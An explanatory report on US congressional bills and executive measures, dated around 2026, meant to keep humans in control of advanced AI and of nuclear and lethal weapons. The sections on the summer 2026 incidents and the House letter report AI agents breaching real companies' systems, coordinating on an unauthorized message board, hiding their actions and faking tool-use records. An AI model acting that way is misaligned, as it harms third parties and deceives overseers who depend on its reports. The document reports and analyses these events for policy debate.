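# Bipartisan bills in the US Congress to keep humans in control of advanced AI

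## What keeping humans in control means in federal law

Since 2023, members of both parties in the United States Congress have written bills meant to keep people in charge of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The bills ask for different things, but they share the idea that people should be able to direct an AI system, know what it is doing, and correct it or stop it. Their sponsors want to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or they can no longer monitor it or shut it down. The bills word this differently, and the wording matters because courts and agencies would have to apply it.

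Most of the bills concern frontier models, the most capable models of the day, which statutes usually define by the amount of computing power or money used to train them. Developers increasingly run these models as AI agents, which take actions such as running code or using websites with little human supervision. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake without that check. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that frontier models now solve complex, multistep problems on their own, and that some have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

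As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a private developer to test a frontier model before releasing it, or to be able to shut it down once it is running.

### Four things a statute can require

A law can name an action and require a person to make the decision before it happens. In a pharmacy, for example, software can check a prescription against the patient's other medicines, but a pharmacist has to approve it before the patient gets the bottle. Applied to AI, this kind of rule gives people direct control, but an AI agent may take thousands of steps in an hour, and a person who has to approve every one is likely to stop reading them. The rule therefore suits a few grave decisions, above all the launch of nuclear weapons.

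A law can require that a frontier model be tested before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and for signs that the model does not follow instructions. One law might only require the developer to run tests and report the results, while another might also let the government keep a model off the market when the results are bad, which amounts to licensing. A law also needs to define "release" carefully, because a company can use a model internally for months before any customer sees it.

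An AI system that passes inspection may still need to be stopped while it is running. The press calls the ability to do this a kill switch. A statute has to settle whether the developer must keep the technical means to halt the system or cut off access to it, and whether a federal official, as well as the company, may use them. These provisions do little once copies of the model are outside the developer's control, because anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produced, can run it.

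A law can also require that the outsiders who oversee an AI developer get information about its work. The developer might have to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to an agency, open its records to an auditor, or leave its employees free to speak to Congress. Information doesn't stop a model by itself, but an official with the power to halt one needs to learn that it has misbehaved in order to act in time.

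Most bills combine several of these requirements. In early December, AP listed the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, with some lawmakers adding a kill switch. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also let officials demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence), which fits none of the four because it would keep such a system from existing.

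### How a bill becomes law

A member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, sometimes after circulating a discussion draft, which has no formal standing. The chamber then refers the bill to a committee with authority over the subject. Most bills go no further, because the committee chair decides which ones get a markup, a session where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on outside checks of AI developers.

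A floor vote follows if the chamber's leaders schedule one. In the House, a simple majority is enough. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate, and ending it normally takes 60 of 100 votes, so a bill with 51 supporters usually fails. A vote to advance a bill does not pass it, a distinction often lost in headlines. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permitting and the energy costs of data centers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that amendments and the vote on final passage still lay ahead.

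Both chambers have to pass the same text, which the president can then sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so President Donald Trump's view matters a great deal. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that he still opposed regulation and that Congress had not reached a consensus.

Sponsors who cannot get floor time for a bill often try to attach it to a must-pass bill, usually the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which nearly always passes. Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act this way in January 2021, as part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, according to a hearing document from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). Congress passed that NDAA over Trump's veto. In late 2026, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to China to the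 fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee. A bill introduced in autumn 2026 is therefore mostly a draft for the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers.

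### What the government has instead of a statute

President Joe Biden imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers by executive order in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* noted. An executive order can use only powers that the president already has, and the next president can revoke it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, treated whether to require testing before release as an open choice for Congress.

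General laws still apply to AI. Hacking is a crime whether a person or an AI does it. In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Liability mostly applies after someone has been harmed, though the prospect of a lawsuit may make a company more careful beforehand.

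The federal government relies on agreements with AI companies to test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give federal testers access to new models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI later in 2026. The Congressional Research Service noted that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, and that such agreements did not cover every frontier company.

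On June 2, 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the partners' early access, which may be well before the public release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

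The order is a narrow means of human control because it sorts models by how well they can attack computers. A model that ignored its operators but hacked poorly would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service saw further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. On the day of the order, OpenAI asked for additional measures, including mandatory testing by CAISI before release. The Decoder attributed this to both real safety concerns and business interest, since large companies can handle such reviews more easily than small ones.

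The agencies finished the detailed framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. People briefed on the framework told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either, and that it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

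These arrangements may not be fully voluntary in practice. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. But the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials evidently have leverage, but Congress has written no standard for its use, and a later president could drop these arrangements as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's.

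### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Between July 11 and 13, a large group of those agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

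On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. A week later Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website in tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

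Lawmakers read the breaches as loss of control mainly because the tests breached real targets. The OpenAI case supports this reading best. The agents did something their developer had not intended, and OpenAI identified them a week after the attack had ended. A kill switch would have been of little use during that week, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to switch off. Kelley reported that Subramanyam responded by seeking language on containment in the FRONTIER Act.

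Anthropic's case is weaker evidence because the company had assigned its models hacking tasks and set the exercise's limits poorly, which looks much like ordinary carelessness. One could reply that the breaches were no less harmful to the affected organizations, and that a developer whose monitoring fails has lost control whatever the cause. Either way, the incidents weaken the case for relying only on testing before release, since the breaches happened during testing. A law would have to cover models that are still inside the company.

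### The September accord

The administration concluded that developers must answer for their products. "If your product does that, you are responsible," said Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, according to MeriTalk. But the administration's main measure was again voluntary, a one-page accord that Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor is to assess it independently, and an independent board committee is to oversee both.

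Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* observed that it sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The signatories acknowledged that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) read as not supporting immediate legislation. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, three days before the pending bills lapse, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31, according to a White House statement carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

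Trump named the task force the Super Intelligence Force after ordering officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It was created on October 4 and must report to him in 120 days, or about February 1. The task force's charter includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who leads the FRONTIER Act, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

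## The sponsors, their coalition and the argument from stewardship

Representatives Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require the largest developers to keep the technical means to slow or stop their systems. "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build," Moran said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In the same statement, he said AI should keep advancing and asked for "achievable policy".

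### What stewardship commits Moran to

A steward looks after something on behalf of others and answers to them for it. Moran's July statement contains no religious argument, although churches use the word for the care of what God has entrusted to people. He has argued from accountability and law for another of his bills, which would make developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a release from his office, he said that he wanted AI to flourish, but "not without accountability and not without human oversight", and that the "rule of law should apply to this new frontier".

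Moran also takes loss of control literally. He opened a Newsweek op-ed, which his office lists as "The AI We're Building Needs a Kill Switch", by citing the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control eventually. Moran wrote that the warning had long seemed like science fiction but "started to read like a forecast" in the summer of 2026.

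Even so, stewardship as Moran defines it is a modest requirement. A company meets it by being able to stop its system, whether or not it ever does. Because Moran thinks AI should keep advancing, he could not easily support a general pause, but a shutdown requirement and a duty to report incidents fit his position well.

The definition leaves open which humans should have control. A company's engineers, a cabinet secretary and a customer who runs an AI agent may disagree about when to switch the agent off. The definition also doesn't specify how reliable the control has to be, or what should happen if a company wants to build a system that nobody knows how to control. In that case, a cautious steward might decide not to build the system.

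The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative site run by the Family Research Council, argues that people "bear moral accountability before God and law" for decisions over life and liberty, and that the law should therefore reserve such decisions for people in fields such as military targeting, policing and health care triage. This is stricter than Moran's definition, which allows a machine to make a decision as long as someone can stop it.

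Whether something is "achievable policy" depends on votes in Congress as well as on AI. In October Moran advertised for an AI policy fellow, saying that safety and innovation "are not mutually exclusive" and that he wanted to be a "trusted policy partner to all stakeholders", according to the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran (2026). He tends to favor limited government intervention in general. At a roundtable on foster care in August, he told Christian charities that governments should let them work in an orderly fashion "but stay out of the way". His AI bills similarly specify what companies must report and be able to do, but mostly let them decide how to build their models.

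### Other grounds for the same bills

Many supporters of these bills argue from national security. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, arguing that the United States needs the means and legal authority to deactivate dangerous systems. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (Siskind, 2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, made a security case for stronger federal oversight. This argument favors provisions that give officials information or emergency powers, such as incident reports, tests of AI systems' skill at hacking or weapons design, and shutdown orders.

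Concern about China crosses party lines easily, but people also use it against regulation. Trump warned in September that restrictions could benefit China. On October 8, Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, took a middle position. He opposed a pause because "China's not going to stop", but he supported a kill switch and wanted Congress to deal with cybersecurity and bioterrorism. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported that Lieu, speaking at the same event, agreed with him on both the pause and the kill switch. Concern about China therefore helps a bill that leaves development alone and hurts one that would slow it.

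A second argument is that growth depends on control. Mark Beall, who heads the advocacy group AI Policy Network, endorsed the kill switch bill by saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to release them sooner and win customers that their competitors can't. Members of both parties like this argument because it presents safety as good for business. It supports technical requirements such as shutdown capability, as well as outside audits, which give customers some reason to believe a developer's promises.

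But if good brakes win customers, companies have a reason to fit them without a law. To support a mandate, Beall's argument needs a further premise, such as that customers can't tell good brakes from bad ones before an accident, or that one company's accident damages trust in all the others. Both are plausible, and the summer's breaches make the second look more so. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also trusts competition but opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says a federal standard could become "a sort of false baseline of safety" that companies would meet but not exceed, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

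Distrust of large technology companies gives lawmakers a different reason to act, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most prominent Republican to invoke it. In June he published an op-ed on the federal government's duty to make AI work for Americans. It covered jobs and data centers as well as safety, and his office reposted it as *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026). In September he began leading an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Many Democrats share his suspicion of the companies. Lawmakers who distrust the companies will want provisions that do not depend on a developer's word, such as mandatory federal testing, independent audits and whistleblower protections. That approach fits awkwardly with Moran's wish to be a partner to everyone, including the companies.

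Others base their case on preventing catastrophe. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, described superintelligent AI as an "AI superweapon" that could defy commands to shut down. He compared the competition with China to a race whose finish line is at the edge of a cliff. If a single failure could be irreversible, being able to shut a system down afterwards is much less useful, which favors licensing or a ban. Casar is the House sponsor of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is ready, according to ExecutiveGov.

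Republicans have accepted a milder version of this argument. Moran's bill is about systems that can cause catastrophic harm, and three House Republicans signed a September letter warning of "true catastrophes". But these Republicans treat catastrophe as a danger to manage while development continues.

### The House task force and the letter of ten

Much of the cooperation in the House goes back to the previous Congress (2023–2024), when House leaders set up a bipartisan task force on AI with 24 members. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, chaired it, and Lieu was co-chair. In April 2026 the two introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which would combine more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By then each was also looking for other partners. Obernolte wrote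 the FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan, and Lieu wrote the kill switch bill with Moran.

On September 15, ten House members led by Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Three were Republicans (Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania), and the seven Democrats included Lieu and Trahan. The group asked the House to "immediately take up legislation that would strengthen AI oversight, security, and transparency", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

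Their main evidence was an independent review of the OpenAI incident, published on August 26 by Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents also looked for ways to hide what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts reviewed contained faked records of tool use. The reviewers called the faking small-scale, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The ten members concluded that the country could not rely on "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting" and called for robust monitoring and independent oversight.

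The members put forward bills that were much milder than their evidence. They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reported that they also pressed for the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set public reporting standards on topics such as training data, and for a bill on AI's environmental impacts. Neither bill would do much about a swarm of agents breaking out of a test. The members probably chose measures that Republicans could accept quickly, consistent with what Moran called "achievable policy".

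The letter had no immediate effect. Johnson canceled the last day of votes that week, and the House left early for a recess that ran through the midterm elections. Two days before the letter, he had told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He wanted any regulation to be a partnership with the companies.

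### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On November 19, Moran, Beyer and Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Beyer already co-chaired an older AI caucus. The new one is the first to focus on AI safety and security, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). Whitesides complained that the debate in Washington too often came down to a choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether".

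He and his co-chairs announced 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called the number of Republicans notable, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus had 21 Democrats and eight Republicans at its launch. Three of the Republicans, Mike Kennedy, Celeste Maloy and Blake Moore, represent Utah. Obernolte also joined, but Franklin and Fitzpatrick, the other two Republicans who signed the September letter, are not on the list.

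The caucus's members, who include Lieu, Obernolte, Trahan and Casar, have quite different plans. The caucus intends to endorse existing bipartisan bills as well as write its own, so it is unlikely to back Casar's ban, which has no Republican lead sponsor. Even established partners disagree. In November, Trahan was considering moving the FRONTIER Act forward without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

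A caucus is an informal group that cannot amend a bill in committee, schedule a vote or force a witness to testify. Whitesides told Politico that he wanted the caucus to be "a conduit" through which members could refine legislation and bring it to the House floor (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). He thought most other House groups focused on educating members or writing bills within one party. The caucus may be especially useful to a member like Moran, who sits on the Ways and Means Committee but whose kill switch bill is pending in the Homeland Security Committee.

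The caucus also plans to respond quickly when an AI system causes a serious incident. It would bring together developers, outside experts and government officials to brief members and their staff, then identify possible policy changes. Lau and colleagues add that members would draw on their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess what caused the incident.

With such briefings, Congress would hear about a breach sooner, but it would depend on what companies choose to share. After the July attack, OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, and the independent review took more than six weeks to come out. A caucus briefing in late July would have rested largely on the company's account. The rapid-response plan would work much better alongside a law requiring developers to report incidents and keep records, which both of Moran's bills would do.

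### Supporters and opponents outside Congress

The groups behind the kill switch bill exist mainly to influence AI policy, so their support is weak evidence of how far concern has spread. They include the AI Policy Network, the Future of Life Institute, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI. Their ultimate goals differ. Beall presented the bill as a way to let American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US executive director, called it "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on the risk that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. This modest bill appeals to both men, but a more ambitious one would probably divide them.

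Support from business carries more weight, because companies would bear some of the costs. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a roadmap that would require incident reports, let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models and establish liability rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large AI developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Such rules, like the mandatory testing that OpenAI requested, would also favor large developers over small ones. That is a reason to examine who pays for a rule, though a rule that suits a large company may still be good.

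Much of the organized criticism of the kill switch bill came from free-market institutions. In addition to Thierer's criticism, an affiliate of the International Center for Law & Economics attacked the bill in the Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The op-ed opens with a rogue AI that has locked its controllers out of its servers, and treats such scenarios as science fiction.

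Thierer also disputed the sponsors' account of the Hugging Face breach. Lieu's office said OpenAI's model "went rogue", but Thierer said the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". He said this in July, and the independent review in August makes his account harder to defend. OpenAI had told its agents to look for ways to exploit computer systems, but not to organize on a hidden message board or fake their records. His doubt that the government could use a shutdown power quickly enough is the stronger objection, and it does not depend on how one describes the incident.

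Some opponents of AI regulation do not oppose a kill switch. When Fox Business asked Trump in April whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, he said "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). But by September he was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president.

### What the polls can show

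When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, they cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which does polling and advocacy on AI. In it, 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The press release gives neither the wording of the question nor the size of the sample, though both matter. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to shut systems down. The poll result is not evidence of support for that power, and support would probably be lower if voters were asked about federal orders to turn off a service that thousands of businesses use.

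Casar cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence and about 25% opposed it. He too did not give the question's wording or the sample size in his WYSO interview. Respondents may get their idea of superintelligence largely from the question, and few people have had to think about the drawbacks of a ban.

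The two results also cannot settle the disagreement between Moran and Casar. If both percentages described the same population, at least 56% would support both a shutdown requirement and a ban. Those positions are consistent, since Congress could ban the most powerful systems and require an off switch for the rest. But the results do not show which bill voters would choose if only one could pass, or whether they would still support either after hearing the case against it. A poll would be more informative if it gave respondents the opponents' best argument first, or made them choose between AI safety and another use of Congress's time.

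Advocacy polls can still show that an idea is not obviously unpopular. A Republican who sees that most Republican voters support a shutdown requirement, even in a friendly poll, has less reason to fear sponsoring one. Smalley also reported that 43% of voters in midterm polling cited by the caucus trusted neither party to handle AI, which may encourage members to work across party lines.

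## Human decisions over nuclear launch and lethal force

In April 2023, more than three years before the House safety caucus existed, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer joined Representative Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The bill covered only the decision to launch, which even people who want far more AI in the military usually agree a person should make. Congress later enacted a weak version of the idea, and in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a much stronger one as part of the annual defense bill.

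### The 2023 bill

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have barred the government from spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system that was not under "meaningful human control". The bill defined an autonomous weapons system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to BillTrack50 (2023), a legislative tracking site. Under the definition of meaningful human control described in Modern Action's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, humans would have had to control the choice of target and the time, place and manner of the weapon's use, so having an officer turn a key after software had made those decisions would not have been enough.

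The sponsors were trying to turn existing policy into law. Truthdig's *Senate Bill Aims to Prevent AI from Launching Nuclear Weapons* noted that the bill cited the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. But a later administration can replace a posture review as easily as it can replace an executive order.

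A spending ban would have had most of its effect years before any launch, when officials decide which systems to build, because breaking an appropriations rule would hardly matter once a missile was in the air. But the bill banned spending on a launch and did not clearly ban spending on developing a system that could carry one out. Its effect on development would have depended on whether Pentagon lawyers saw any point in building a system nobody could legally use.

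The House bill had 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan (2023). The only cosponsors of Markey's Senate version were Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders, none of whom is a Republican. Both bills were still in committee when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

### The policy Congress enacted in 2024

By then Congress had addressed the subject in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, confirms that Congress enacted the section. It is headed "Sense of Congress", a label for opinions that create no legal duty. It also states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", meaning that a person must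 act before a weapon can be used.

The provision declares what the United States intends and has very little legal force. Congress did not cut off any money, prohibit any system or require an official to certify that the safeguards still worked. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described the provision as a statement of policy, which is more accurate than the claim in Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it kept final authorization "firmly under human control". Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision.

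The 2024 law dropped the 2023 bill's spending ban and its definition of meaningful human control. The law covers some things the bill did not, such as AI used to check that an order came from the president. But it protects human action only in carrying out a decision, whereas the posture review also covered the information behind that decision. Encode noted that the policy allows AI in early warning. If a president believed, because of faulty software, that missiles were on their way, and officers then launched a response by hand, every human action the law protects would have taken place.

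A year later, section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The Institute for Law & AI considers this section one of the most important provisions for the government's oversight of AI development. The committee may help senior officials plan for more capable systems, but creating it does not restrict any weapon. The institute also lists a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons. Waivers matter because the Pentagon itself sets the main rules for these weapons.

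### Approving a strike and stopping one

Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones (U.S. Senate, 2026). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has already selected. A weapon that can select and engage targets itself counts as autonomous, even if a supervisor can override it.

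Suppose an armed drone detects a truck on a road. If the operator has to approve each strike, the drone sends her an image and holds its fire until she confirms. If she can only interrupt, the drone attacks unless she objects in time. The two arrangements look similar while she is paying attention and the radio works, but if an enemy jams the signal or she is busy with twenty other drones, the drone will still fire under the second arrangement but not the first.

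Human approval means little if the operator has three seconds to decide and sees only what the software shows her. Requiring it still matters a great deal, because the system does not kill anyone if she does nothing.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is weaker than a ban because it sets no minimum. The Pentagon could decide that a commander exercises enough judgment by switching on a particular weapon over a certain area and letting it find its own targets. This would comply with the directive, but a ban on strikes without human approval would prohibit it.

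The directive's wording is flexible because a ship defending itself against missiles and a drone flying over a city need different kinds of supervision. A single rule would probably be too strict for one or too loose for the other. But this flexibility requires trust in the officials who decide what is appropriate, and they can also change the directive itself. Liang reports that Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026, ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it.

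### The Democratic bills of 2026

That trust was already low among Democrats. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. Several senators concluded that Congress should set the limits rather than leave them to a contract dispute.

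Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without human authorization", according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). The bill's own language on killing is looser. Responsible Statecraft quotes it as barring such use "without appropriate levels of human judgment", which repeats the directive's open standard.

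The Pentagon insisted that it already complied with the limits Slotkin wanted, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. If so, the bill would require little change from the military, but it would prevent a future secretary from dropping the limits without going to Congress. Slotkin told Pentagon officials at a hearing that they had "really no law" to guide them and that Congress was to blame.

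Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, followed with the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on June 2. She had no cosponsors and planned to offer parts of the bill as amendments to the defense bill, according to Defense One (2026). She wanted to ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as from the decision to launch them, which would have restored part of the 2023 definition.

Two days later Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly uses "ultimate human responsibility" to mean that a commander or operator can understand the context in which a weapon operates, can supervise, interrupt or end its use of force, and can make sure it obeys the law. The bill does not require anyone to approve individual strikes.

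Even the power to interrupt has a large exception. The bill requires it only "when appropriate given system design", and all the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could build a missile with no radio link and argue that the design does not allow interruption. The manufacturer's design would then determine how much human control the law requires, even though such a law is meant to set that requirement for manufacturers.

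Kelly's rules on testing are firmer. The Pentagon could not field a weapon that can choose and attack targets without human supervision until its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had certified it. The review would have to include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the weapon fail, under conditions such as jamming and false signals. The Pentagon would have to retest the weapon after any significant software update. A separate database, modeled on aviation reporting systems, would collect malfunctions and near misses, including cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire.

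### Coons, Reed and the reliability threshold

The most important proposal was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which two senior Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, introduced on June 8 (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its official purposes include a policy on "maximizing autonomy" in the military and requirements for review and verification. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he was well placed to negotiate the text into the defense bill.

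Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo on the bill, which said the Pentagon should have human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". On this view, people supervise weapons because the weapons still make too many mistakes, and can stop once the weapons are reliable enough.

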